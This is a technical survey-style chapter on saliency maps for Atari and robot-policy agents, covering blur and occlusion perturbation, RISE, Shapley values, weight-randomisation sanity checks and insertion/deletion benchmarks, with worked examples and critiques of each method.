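Greydanus and colleagues chose a blur to avoid the side effects of a grey square, which, in their example, might make a classifier more confident that a photograph contains an elephant. They make a blurred copy $A(I_t)$ of the current frame $I_t$ and blend it into the original around the position $(i,j)$:

$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot (1-M_{ij}) + A(I_t)\odot M_{ij}$$

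The mask $M_{ij}$ has values between 0 and 1. It is highest at $(i,j)$ and falls off as a bell curve with a variance of 25, which is a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The blur has a standard deviation of 3 pixels. With $z$ for the list of logits, $I_{1:t}$ for all the frames so far and $I'_{1:t}$ for the same frames with only the latest one altered, the scores for the actor and the critic are

$$S_\pi = \tfrac12\,\lVert z(I_{1:t}) - z(I'_{1:t})\rVert^2, \qquad S_V = \tfrac12\,\big(V(I_{1:t}) - V(I'_{1:t})\big)^2$$

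They compute the actor's and critic's maps at every fifth pixel in each direction, enlarge them to the size of the screen and overlay the actor's in blue and the critic's in red. This spacing misses little, because if the mask peaks at 1, every pixel away from the edge of the frame gets a value of at least 0.85 from the mask centred on the nearest sampled pixel. The mask value is still 0.61 five pixels from the centre, so a small object brightens several neighbouring sampled pixels and its highlight is wider than the object.

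These settings suit small objects. A single white pixel on black keeps about 2 per cent of its brightness under this blur, while the middle of a white block 20 pixels wide hardly changes. The method therefore almost erases an object like a Pong ball but only softens the edges of a large one. Blurring doesn't change an area of uniform colour, so empty space scores exactly zero even if the agent relies on that space being empty.

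The gradient can be used to approximate the effect of the blur. If $v$ is the change that the blur makes to the frame and $g$ is the gradient of one logit, then to a linear approximation that logit changes by $\sum_i g_i v_i$, which is the derivative in the direction of $v$ multiplied by the length of $v$. Greydanus and colleagues suggest that this explains why their maps are easier to read than gradient maps. A gradient covers every possible change to the pixels, including many that make no visual sense, whereas the blur tests a single meaningful change.

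The approximation fails when the output is saturated, which is where blurring is most useful. In the earlier saturation example, a ball of brightness 2 had a gradient of zero, although removing it took the output from 1 to 0. Blurring the ball to a brightness of 0.04 lowers the output to 0.04 and gives a score of about 0.46. The score also depends on the length of $v$, because it isn't divided by that length. If two objects have the same gradient and one is five times fainter, blurring the fainter one changes the output by a fifth as much, and its score is 25 times lower because the change is squared. Some of the brightness in these maps therefore reflects the contrast of objects on the screen.

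Greydanus and colleagues used the maps to look for the faults of weak agents as well as the strategies of strong ones. Their partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents seemed to track not the ghosts but the corridors, which change in appearance as Pac-Man eats the dots. This led the researchers to check the rewards, and they noticed that the agent received zero reward when a ghost caught it, so it had little reason to learn that ghosts are bad. The map's failure to highlight the ghosts fits both the agent's play and its rewards, which together make stronger evidence than the map alone.

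Their Pong agent is a more awkward case. After it played a shot that the opponent could not return, the map centred on the ball. They explain this by noting that neither paddle could alter the outcome any more, but that means the map showed pixels having an effect when the agent's own moves could no longer affect the point.

They also shrank the values in the agent's memory by 1 per cent. In Pong and Breakout, this changed the policy most just before the ball reached the paddle. They treat this result as preliminary, since the policy may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

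### Painting over whole objects

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, altered one object at a time. Their program finds objects by template matching, which slides a small picture of each object across the screen and marks close matches. It then paints over an object $o$ in the background colour and computes

$$w_o = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

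where $s$ is the original screen, $s_o$ is the screen without the object and $a$ is the action the agent chose. A positive $w_o$ marks a "good" object, whose removal lowers the expected reward, and a negative one marks a "bad" object. Unlike the squared scores of Greydanus and colleagues, these keep the sign. Iyer and colleagues put the cost at $2k$ runs for $k$ objects, though $k+1$ would do, because the original screen needs only one run.

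The method requires someone to list the objects. Li and colleagues, who introduced it, made the templates by hand for each game. The map cannot highlight anything without a template, such as the maze walls or the displayed score. With stacked frames, the user must paint the object out of all four images, or the older ones will still show where it was.

Iyer and colleagues tested whether people could match the maps to gameplay. Forty participants watched five-second clips of Ms. Pac-Man and judged whether three frames of a saliency map came from the same clip. They were right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. Their accuracy rose from 56.5 per cent in the first half of the trials to 65.5 per cent in the second. The maps therefore give people some useful information, but not much, and a correct match does not show that the scores reflect the agent's choice.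 The score also has a weakness common to all maps of a single Q-value, which SARFA was designed to correct.

### When the replacement adds information

Painting over a dot in Ms. Pac-Man produces an ordinary frame in which the player has already eaten the dot. The network's estimate of future points falls because fewer are left to collect, so the saliency score measures the difference between an eaten dot and an uneaten one. That difference may be useful, but it differs from the effect of not knowing whether the dot is there.

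In Breakout, a black patch can make a useful object appear harmful. Suppose the critic assigns a value of 5 to a frame with a nearly complete wall, and covering one column of bricks with a black patch raises the value to 7 because the patch looks like a tunnel. The squared score is $\tfrac12 \times 2^2 = 2$, so the map highlights the column. A signed score, the original value minus the altered one, would be 5 − 7 = −2 and would suggest that the bricks are bad for the agent, although it earns points by hitting them. The same patch over the black space below the wall changes no pixels, so its score is zero.

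Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, describe a similar problem with photographs. A strong replacement, such as a plain canvas, tends to add information. If an oval region of a picture is revealed on a plain canvas, a classifier may recognise a balloon. They found a blurred canvas safer because it has no sharp edges, but blurring is a weaker replacement and often removes too little information from a small region, since a good classifier can fill in the details from the surroundings.

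Even a replacement that resembles nothing in the game can give a misleading score, because the network may be reacting to a frame unlike those it was trained on. Repeating the measurement with several replacements is an easy precaution. If the ball scores highly whether the researcher blurs it, paints it out or moves it a few pixels, the score is less likely to be an artifact of any one edit.

### Two cues where either is enough

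Altering one region at a time has another weakness, which no choice of replacement can fix. Suppose a Pong agent goes up when it sees either the ball or the opponent's paddle high on the screen. (The agents that collapsed when their opponent became invisible were not like this.) Let the output be 1 if the agent goes up and 0 if it stays put, and compare this agent with one that needs both cues:

| Visible | Either cue is enough | Both cues needed |
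|---|---|---|
| Ball and paddle | 1 | 1 |
| Ball only | 1 | 0 |
| Paddle only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

If an agent needs to see either the ball or the paddle to move, removing just one leaves its output at 1. Both objects therefore score zero and the map is blank, even though removing both would stop the agent from moving. If the agent needs to see both, removing either one changes the output from 1 to 0. Each object then scores 1, and the scores add up to twice the effect of removing both.

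Shapley values avoid the blank map by averaging over the orders in which the cues could appear. If the ball appears first, it raises the first agent's output from 0 to 1 and the paddle then adds nothing. If the paddle appears first, it gets the 1 and the ball gets 0. The averages are

$$\phi_{\text{ball}} = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = \tfrac12, \qquad \phi_{\text{paddle}} = \tfrac12$$

and they add up to 1, the difference between seeing both cues and seeing neither. But the agent that needs both cues gets exactly the same values, because there whichever cue appears second receives the 1. A researcher who reports only "one half each" has hidden the difference between an agent that can cope without the ball and one that cannot. With two objects, it is better to publish all four outputs.

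### Random masks

Petsiuk and colleagues' method, RISE, hides many regions at once and at random. With $m_k$ for the $k$-th of $N$ masks, the score of pixel $i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[m_i]}\sum_{k=1}^{N} F(x\odot m_k)\, m_{k,i}$$

Each mask starts as a coarse grid whose cells are 1 with a fixed probability and 0 otherwise. The program enlarges the grid, with smooth interpolation, until it is slightly larger than the image, then crops it to the image's size at a random offset. Petsiuk and colleagues avoid masking pixels independently because scattered tiny changes can distort a classifier's output and there would be far too many possible masks to sample well.

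*Explaining by Removing* (2020) restates the score, ignoring the masks' smooth edges, as the network's average output over the masks that keep the pixel. A pixel with no influence therefore scores the overall average, not zero. In the example where either cue is enough, suppose each mask keeps the ball, the paddle and the displayed score independently with probability one half. The average output is 1 when the ball is visible, 1 when the paddle is visible, and 0.75 when the displayed score is visible, although the agent ignores it. Subtracting the overall average of 0.75 leaves 0.25, 0.25 and 0. Random masks therefore detect both interchangeable cues, provided the reader compares each pixel's score with the overall average.

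RISE maps have sampling error because the masks are random. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) ran RISE with 4,000 masks on an 8-by-8 grid for each image. The map from Greydanus and colleagues takes about 256 runs of the network and has no randomness.

### Shapley values for agents

For any set of features $\mathcal F$ with $n$ members, let $v(C)$ be the output when only the features in $C$ are known. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

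$$\phi_i = \sum_{C\subseteq \mathcal F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in $C$ come before $i$. Shapley proved that only this formula meets four conditions: the values add up to $v(\mathcal F)-v(\varnothing)$; features that always contribute equally get equal values; a feature that never contributes gets zero; and the values for a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sums of the values for each game. The conditions do not determine $v(C)$ itself, and for a policy trained with every feature present, someone has to decide what the policy would do when some are missing.

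Beechey and colleagues average the policy over the situations that the agent meets in normal play and that agree with the known features:

$$v(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s'\mid s_C)\,\pi(s',a)$$

One example is a car that passes two road signs. At the first junction, the sign shows a right arrow and 10 miles, and the car turns right. At the second, it shows a left arrow and 2 miles, and the car turns left. With no information, the probability of a right turn is one half. Either the arrow or the distance is enough to identify the junction, so knowing either one raises the probability at the first junction to 1, and each gets a Shapley value of one quarter.

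These values would be the same even if the car's program read only the arrow, because the distance is correlated with the arrow in the car's experience and gets credit for that. The alternative is to fill in the hidden features from a randomly chosen situation, regardless of the known ones. For a program that reads only the arrow, this gives the arrow one half and the distance zero. But it also gives the program signs that do not exist, such as a right arrow at 2 miles. Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional average for this reason, and add that trained networks rarely ignore a feature completely.

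For a saliency map, I would favor random replacement because it is closer to what a pixel's effect means, even though it creates frames the game could never produce.

 

Conditional Shapley values would credit the ball even in the imagined Pong network that uses only the opponent's paddle. They measure how much the visible features help predict the agent's move, but they don't show whether the ball's pixels affected the network.

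### Explaining the action and explaining the return

A feature can be important to the action or to the return, and the same road signs show the difference. At the first junction both roads to the destination are equally long, so the sign determines the turn but has no effect on the return. Beechey and colleagues give the arrow and the distance one quarter each for the action and zero each for the return. At the second junction a wrong turn takes the car off the map. The return is 9 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one, so turning at random gives an expected return of 4. The sign adds the other 5, which is split equally between the arrow and the distance, giving each 2.5.

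The value for the return is computed by letting the agent act on partial information whenever it is in the situation under study and on full information everywhere else. This isolates one decision, so it does not measure the effect on play over a whole game.

Explaining the return also differs from explaining a prediction of it. In one noughts-and-crosses example, the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent must block. Every game between these two players ends in a draw, so the predicted return is always zero, and every square gets a Shapley value of zero when the prediction is explained. When the return itself is explained, the opponent's two marks get the highest values, because an agent that could not see them might lose by failing to block.

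Beechey and colleagues warn that Shapley values do not reveal causal mechanisms or an agent's internal reasoning, and their own work shows how easy the values are to misread. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, they accidentally swapped the contributions of the two coordinates in a taxi game and interpreted the swapped values. They later corrected the interpretation and attributed the error to looking at only some of the terms in the sum. Averaging over many frames does not help, because they prove that a feature's average contribution to the probability of an action is always zero over the agent's normal play. This is because each contribution is a deviation from an average over that same play.

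### The cost of evaluating coalitions

The formula needs $v(C)$ for all $2^n$ sets of features. This is easy for five objects, which have 32 sets, but the 256 spots of a blur map have about $10^{77}$, and the number of sets of 28,224 input values has nearly 8,500 digits. Each set also requires an average over situations, so the computation for an exact explanation grows as $2^n$ times the number of situations. Explaining the return takes even more computation, because each combination of a set and a situation defines a slightly different policy whose return must be estimated. Beechey and colleagues describe a 4-by-4 game of Minesweeper, with 16 features and about 175,000 situations, as the feasible limit of exact computation.

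Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train networks to estimate Shapley values instead. One network learns the average action probability when some features are hidden, and another learns the Shapley values that best fit those averages. After training, an explanation takes a single run. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 situations, the mean squared errors fell below 0.01. Replacing the first network with samples of one situation at a time halved the training time.

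Beechey and Şimşek also trained on versions with 24, 30 and 36 features, the largest with at least 280 billion situations, and the number of training steps hardly grew. Nobody can compute the exact values for games of that size, so these runs show that training stabilizes, but not that the answers are right. They acknowledge that the second network learns to explain the first one's approximations. A screen also has far more than 36 pixels, so the practical route for Atari agents is to group the pixels into a few objects and accept that the result depends on the grouping.

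### Random masks for robot policies

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, apply random masking to a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Their Interventional Significance Score (ISS) works as follows at each time step:

1. Run the policy on the clear images and record its action $a^*$.
2. Draw a random mask $m_k$ on a 7-by-7 grid, enlarge it, and replace the hidden parts of the images with a blurred copy.
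3. Run the policy again and measure the squared distance between the new action and $a^*$.
4. Add this distance to the score of every hidden location.
5. Repeat for $N$ masks and divide by $N(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of keeping a cell.

In one formula, with $\tilde x_k$ for the partly blurred images,

$$S = \frac{1}{N(1-p)}\sum_{k=1}^N \lVert \pi(\tilde x_k) - a^*\rVert^2\,(1-m_k)$$

This method reverses RISE by averaging the damage over the masks that hide a location. To save time, the program can compute maps for only some time steps and interpolate between them.

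The Nuisance Mass Ratio (NMR) is the share of a map's highest-scoring pixels that fall on nuisance, meaning things the robot should not need, including walls, reflections and distracting objects. The simulator labels every pixel as part of the robot, part of the objects and surfaces that the task needs, or nuisance. A ratio of 0.3 at the top 10 per cent means that three in ten of the pixels in the top 10 per cent by score lie on nuisance.

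Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the policy π0.5 on 18 simulated tasks and tested it on these and 23 new ones. It succeeded in 59 per cent of trials on the familiar tasks and 24 per cent on the new ones. Across all 41 tasks and five random seeds, the correlation between the ratio and the success rate was −0.77 at the top 10 per cent, meaning the robot tended to fail more often on tasks where the map highlighted more nuisance.

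The correlation is strong, but it is weaker evidence about generalisation than it seems. The 205 points are not independent, since 13 of the 18 familiar tasks had the same success rate with every seed. The researchers tried five cut-offs and adopted the one with the strongest correlation. They also pooled familiar and new tasks, so part of the correlation may reflect the gap between the two groups. Tasks with small objects are probably harder, and they also have more background in view, which would raise the ratio even for a map of random scores. Comparing each ratio with the share of the image that is nuisance would address this last problem.

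### The comparison with other maps

Zhang and colleagues compared the score with two others, the attention that each image patch receives in the last layer of the vision encoder and the size of the patch's internal representation (its token norm). They distorted the nuisance regions in three ways and measured how closely the change in each map followed the change in the robot's action:

| Map | Correlation with the change in action | Similarity of the map after adding noise |
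|---|---|---|
| ISS | 0.64 to 0.78 | 0.995 |
| Attention | 0.49 to 0.64 | 0.959 |
| Token norm | 0.33 to 0.47 | 0.999 |

ISS does best in the first column, as expected, because it is computed from changes in the action. The other two maps come from the vision encoder, before the network has combined the image with the instruction, so they cannot depend on what the robot is about to do. A harder comparison would have included gradients or the single-patch blurring used by Greydanus and colleagues.

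The token-norm map was the most stable in the noise test, but the researchers rank ISS first because they plot stability against the change in the robot's action. That change was 0.002 for ISS and attention and 0.011 for token norm. It should depend on the policy and the noise, not on the map computed afterwards, so it is unclear why it differs between maps or why it should count against one.

A map with 100 masks took 5.18 seconds, about 66 times as long as one run of the policy. Removing each of the 768 image patches separately would take several times longer. Using only 100 masks makes the scores less precise, however. At the chosen setting of $p = 0.3$, each cell is hidden in about 70 of the 100 masks, give or take 5. Because the formula always divides by 70, a cell that is hidden 75 times by chance scores about 7 per cent more than average, even if it has no influence. With 4,000 masks,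 this error would be about 1 per cent.

### Does blurring earn the word "causal"?

Zhang and colleagues describe ISS as an estimate of the causal influence of visual regions. This is right in one sense, because masking, unlike reading attention weights, intervenes on the pixels. But ISS estimates something narrower than the name suggests.

The formal definition replaces one patch's internal representation with its average over the training data, to avoid off-distribution inputs. The experiments instead blur the image, and at $p = 0.3$ they blur about 70 per cent of it at a time, although the comparison of settings calls $p$ the masking ratio, which would mean 30 per cent. The score therefore measures how the policy behaves when most of the scene is blurred. If the robot uses the wall only when it cannot see its gripper clearly, the wall will score highly even though it doesn't affect the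 action when the image is clear.

The score also has no natural zero. Suppose only the gripper matters and hiding it changes the action by 1 unit. The gripper scores 1, but the wall scores 0.7 because the gripper is also hidden in 70 per cent of the masks that hide the wall. Zhang and colleagues reply that the ranking is unaffected, which is true with enough masks, and a ratio based on the top 10 per cent of pixels depends only on the ranking. But their formal definition selects the locations that make up the top 10 per cent of the total score, and adding a constant to every score changes how many locations are selected.

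They justify the squared distance by proving that it is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two action distributions if both are bell curves of the same fixed width. π0.5 generates actions by flow matching instead of outputting such a curve. Flow matching gradually turns random noise into an action and can represent several distinct ways of doing a task. The researchers accept that the score can fail when there are several good actions, since two equally good movements may be far apart.

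Calling a feature a "nuisance" also assumes that a competent robot should not use it. A shadow can show how high the gripper is above the table, so a policy that uses it is not necessarily making a mistake. To find out whether the wall's colour causes failures, an experimenter would change only that colour in the simulator and have the robot attempt the task again.

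## Checking a map against the network

A map that highlights the ball in Pong looks right even if the network doesn't use the ball. To check the map, a researcher has to compare it with something else, such as a damaged copy of the network, the network's response to a partly covered screen, or a cause of the network's actions that the researcher planted. Damaging the network takes little computation and needs no new images, so it is a sensible first check.

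### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of a classifier's output layer with random numbers and recomputed the map for the same image. They then randomised the layers below as well, one after another, until no learned weights remained. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change as the layers are randomised.

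They compared the maps by several measures, including the rank correlation of the pixel scores with and without their signs. Their main example was Inception v3, a large classifier of photographs:

| Method | What happened to the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | It changed | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | It changed | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | It hardly changed | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM (the product of the two methods above) | It hardly changed | Fail |
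| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | The signs changed, but the outline of the object remained | Depends on the measure |

In the last row, the rank correlation between signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. When the signs were ignored, the correlation stayed high, and a viewer could still make out the photographed bird in the map. Both methods multiply a gradient by the pixel values, so the image remains visible even when the gradient is noise.

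In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, although the network had learned no connection between digits and labels. An agent trained on rewards has no labels to shuffle, but a researcher could run the same test on a policy trained to imitate a player's moves.

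A map that fails the test reflects little of what the randomised layers had learned, provided that randomising them really changed the network's behaviour. A map that passes depends on the weights in some way, but the pixels it highlights may still not be the ones the network uses.

### How an untrained network can outline the ball

Adebayo and colleagues note that the maps that failed look much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no neural network. They explain the resemblance using a network with one convolutional filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions.

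For example, suppose a row of pixels is 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, with a bright object in the middle, and the filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. The results are 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, and the ReLU leaves 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, so the output is 1. Its gradient is −1 at the second pixel, +1 at the third and zero elsewhere. The map marks the left edge of the object, and would do so wherever the object was, even though the filter is untrained.

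In two dimensions, with $a$ equal to 1 where a unit is active and 0 where it is not, and $w$ for the weights of a 3-by-3 filter, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{p,q\,\in\,\{-1,0,1\}} w_{pq}\,a_{i+p,\,j+q}$$

Only the pattern of active units around a pixel matters, and it stays the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge. Adebayo and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that something similar happens in deeper networks. An Atari screen usually has a few flat-coloured objects on a plain background, so an edge detector would outline the ball, the paddle and the bricks, as a viewer expects a good map to do.

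### When an unchanged map is the right answer

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) objects that the result depends on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. If a random network's map highlights the digit, and the trained network uses the digit, the two maps will be similar even if the method is perfect.

They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digit images, then trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the shape. In another, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object in their examples, and its maps clearly differed from those of random networks, so it passed the test, as did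 the plain gradient.

This is good evidence that guided backpropagation depends at least partly on the weights, but weaker evidence that it can explain a choice between actions. Training changes the early layers too, so a map could pass these tests without depending on the last layers, a lack of dependence that Sixt and colleagues found for several propagation rules.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from two kinds of test that gave conflicting results. When they randomised the network's weights, guided backpropagation did worse than gradient methods. But when they blurred the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 photographs and tracked the classifier's output, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

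Part of their explanation is that noise lowers the similarity between any two maps. A common measure, structural similarity, compares small patches $A$ and $B$ of the two maps and includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C$ is a small constant. Suppose a method ignores the randomised layers, so that the meaningful part of its map, with a variance of 1, stays exactly the same. If each map also contains unrelated noise with a variance of 4, the covariance is 1 and each variance is 5, so the factor is about 2/10, or 0.2. Without the noise it would be 1. The noisy method appears to pass and the clean one fails, although both ignore the same layers. Gradients of deep ReLU networks are often noisy in this way.

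A half-random network also keeps some of its old behaviour. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, no output computed from them can respond to it either, whatever the weights above. Strongly active units also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues derive a formula for the case where the weights are random and normally distributed, and one group of units is at least five times as active as another of the same size. By this formula, when the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the weaker group's contribution matches or exceeds it at most about 6 per cent of the time. So if the Pong ball strongly activates the convolutional layers, a faithful map may still highlight it even when every layer above them is random.

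Binder and colleagues conclude that the check should only pass or fail methods, not rank those that pass. They also suggest measuring the change only at pixels to which the lower layers respond. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* adds that the behaviour depends on how the experimenter draws the random weights, so the check is worth repeating with weights drawn another way.

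In the image experiments of *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), every method that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to the weights.

Researchers still read too much into passing the randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found low similarity between maps from before and after randomisation and took it as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", but maps of pure noise would also have had low similarity.

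### Randomising Atari agents

Huber and colleagues ran this check on DQN agents for Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders, with 1,000 states from each game. They compared five methods that alter the input:

- Occlusion Sensitivity covers one small square at a time and scores it by the Q-value of the chosen action.
- Noise Sensitivity is their name for the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues.
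- SARFA scores a region by its effect on the choice of action.
- RISE hides many regions at random.
- LIME divides the frame into patches of similar pixels, blacks out random combinations of patches and fits a simple model that gives each patch a weight.

Most of the maps changed clearly as the layers became random. LIME did badly on one measure, which compares the edges in two maps, but probably only because all its maps of a frame have the same patch boundaries.

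A more serious problem with the blur method was that its maps depended little on the output layer, which computes a value for each action. Huber and colleagues tried two changes to find out why. Covering the spots in black instead of blurring them made hardly any difference. Scoring each spot by the chosen action's Q-value, as Occlusion Sensitivity does, made the maps depend much more on the output layer.

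The algebra suggests why. If blurring a spot changes the last hidden layer by $\Delta h$, and $W$ contains the output weights for $m$ actions, the outputs change by $W\Delta h$. For independent random weights with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared change is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert W\Delta h\rVert^2 = m\,\sigma^2\,\lVert\Delta h\rVert^2$$

On average, then, the score depends only on how much the blur disturbs the hidden layer. With normally distributed weights, individual scores vary around this average by about 33 per cent for 18 actions and 141 per cent for one. Summing over many actions therefore averages out much of what the output weights contribute. Subtracting the mean change over the actions would remove a component shared by all the logits, but it would not solve this problem.

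A drawback of the proposed fix is that it scores a region by the chosen action's Q-value alone, which in a DQN mostly reflects how well the game is going. The fix also drops the squaring, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from ignoring the other actions.

### Revealing or deleting pixels in order

If a map passes the randomisation test, researchers can test it more directly with deletion and insertion curves. To draw a deletion curve, they cover the pixels in order of importance, highest first, and record the model's output after each step. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) explains that a steep fall suggests the top-ranked pixels matter to the model, so a small area under the curve is good. For an insertion curve, they start with a covered image and reveal the pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

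Suppose a Pong frame has four patches, and the output is 0 when all are hidden. Revealing the ball adds 0.6, revealing the paddle adds 0.4, and the displayed score and the wall add nothing. Here are the curves for two maps that rank the patches in opposite orders, with the number of patches rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Order in the map | Insertion curve | Area | Deletion curve | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
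| Ball, paddle, score, wall | 0, 0.6, 1, 1, 1 | 0.775 | 1, 0.4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.225 |
| Score, wall, paddle, ball | 0, 0, 0, 0.4, 1 | 0.225 | 1, 1, 1, 0.6, 0 | 0.775 |

The first map is better on both curves. The curves depend only on how a map ranks the pixels, so a map that scores the ball a hundred times higher than the paddle gets the same area under each curve as one that scores it only slightly higher.

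Insertion and deletion can disagree when either of two cues is enough. For example, an agent might need to see either the ball or the paddle, but not both. If two maps rank the ball first, but one ranks the paddle second and the other ranks it last, both have an insertion area of 0.875, because revealing the ball raises the output to 1. Their deletion areas are 0.375 and 0.875, because the output stays at 1 until both cues are removed. Insertion alone would not show that the second map missed the paddle.

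The deletion test is nearly circular for perturbation maps. An occlusion map ranks regions by how far the output falls when a black square covers them. If the deletion test uses the same squares and colour, its first step must produce the largest fall that any single square can. Huber and colleagues left deletion out for this reason. Insertion is less circular because it tests the same pixels on a mostly covered screen.

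### How the fill colour changes the ranking

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, turned the question round and tested the tests. They used one classifier of small photographs, four saliency methods and an edge detector. To score a map, they covered up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels one at a time and averaged the fall in the output:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle\sum_{k=1}^{L}\big(f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\big)\right\rangle$$

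Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ steps, $L$ is the number of steps, and the angle brackets stand for an average over images. A larger value is better when the most important pixels are changed first.

Gradient times input ranked first when Tomsett and colleagues covered pixels with the dataset's average colour, but SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, ranked first when they used random colours. When they deleted the least important pixels first, which should do little damage if the map is right, the ranking reversed and the edge detector did about as well as the best method. They explain that an edge detector gives low scores to large areas of even colour, and painting over those areas removes little information. Painting an edge in the average colour also leaves a visible line in its place.

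The rankings also varied from image to image. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking on every image and 0 means no more agreement than chance, the highest agreement was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. Values below 0.65 are usually considered unreliable. Tomsett and colleagues studied only one network and present the result as a warning about what can happen, but it still gives good reason not to trust a small difference in average area.

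*Poly-CAM* (2022) points out that both procedures tend to produce images unlike the training data, and uses a blurred fill to reduce the problem. In an Atari game, filling with black is often a natural way to remove an object. But it cannot hide the tunnel in Breakout, which is already black, so highlighting the tunnel does not improve a map's score in an insertion test with black fill.

### Insertion curves for four Atari games

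Huber and colleagues started from a fully covered frame and revealed 84 pixels, about 1.2 per cent of the frame, at each step. They measured the Q-value and the advantage of the action the agent had chosen on the original frame. They divided the Q-value, but not the advantage, by its value on the original frame. They ran each test on 1,000 states per game, with a black cover and with a cover of random pixel values, and included randomly generated maps for comparison.

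The table gives the average areas. LIME was tried with three ways of dividing the frame into patches, and each row shows the best of the three results.

| Game, output and cover | Occlusion | Blur | SARFA | RISE | LIME | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, Q-value, black | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.83 | 0.53 |
| Breakout, Q-value, black | 3.16 | 3.04 | 1.97 | 3.39 | 7.48 | 2.13 |
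| Frostbite, Q-value, black | 5.65 | 0.58 | 1.53 | 2.40 | 5.12 | 0.51 |
| Space Invaders, Q-value, black | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Pac-Man, advantage, black | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Breakout, advantage, black | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Frostbite, advantage, black | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders, advantage, black | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
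| Pac-Man, Q-value, random | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Breakout, Q-value, random | −0.72 | −1.01 | −3.19 | −0.97 | −0.48 | −2.21 |
| Frostbite, Q-value, random | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Space Invaders, Q-value, random | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.80 | −0.39 | −0.81 | −1.10 |
| Pac-Man, advantage, random | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Breakout, advantage, random | −0.42 | −1.52 | −0.92 | 0.85 | −0.05 | −0.76 |
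| Frostbite, advantage, random | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Space Invaders, advantage, random | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

With the black cover, Occlusion Sensitivity beat SARFA in all four games when measured on the Q-value but lost to it in all four when measured on the advantage. This is the benchmark's most convincing result, and it supports choosing a method according to the output one wants to explain. The maps are also consistent with it, since none of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at highlighted the displayed score, while the other methods' maps regularly did.

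These leads disappear with the random cover. When the advantage was measured in Frostbite and Space Invaders, no method did better than random maps. Huber and colleagues suspected that the methods did well only when tested with the kind of cover used to make their maps, so they recomputed the occlusion maps with grey squares. In Pac-Man, the Q-value area with the random cover rose from 0.54 to 2.98, while the area with the black cover fell from 3.08 to 0.32, below that of a random map. Changing the colour of the squares moved occlusion from among the best methods to among the worst with the black cover, and did the reverse with the random cover.

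The areas suggest that the network often could not interpret the frames it was given. Every Q-value curve ends at 1, so an average area of 5.65 means the Frostbite agent gave many partly covered frames far higher values than the real one. Some agents gave the fully covered frame a large negative value, although a player's score in these games never goes down.

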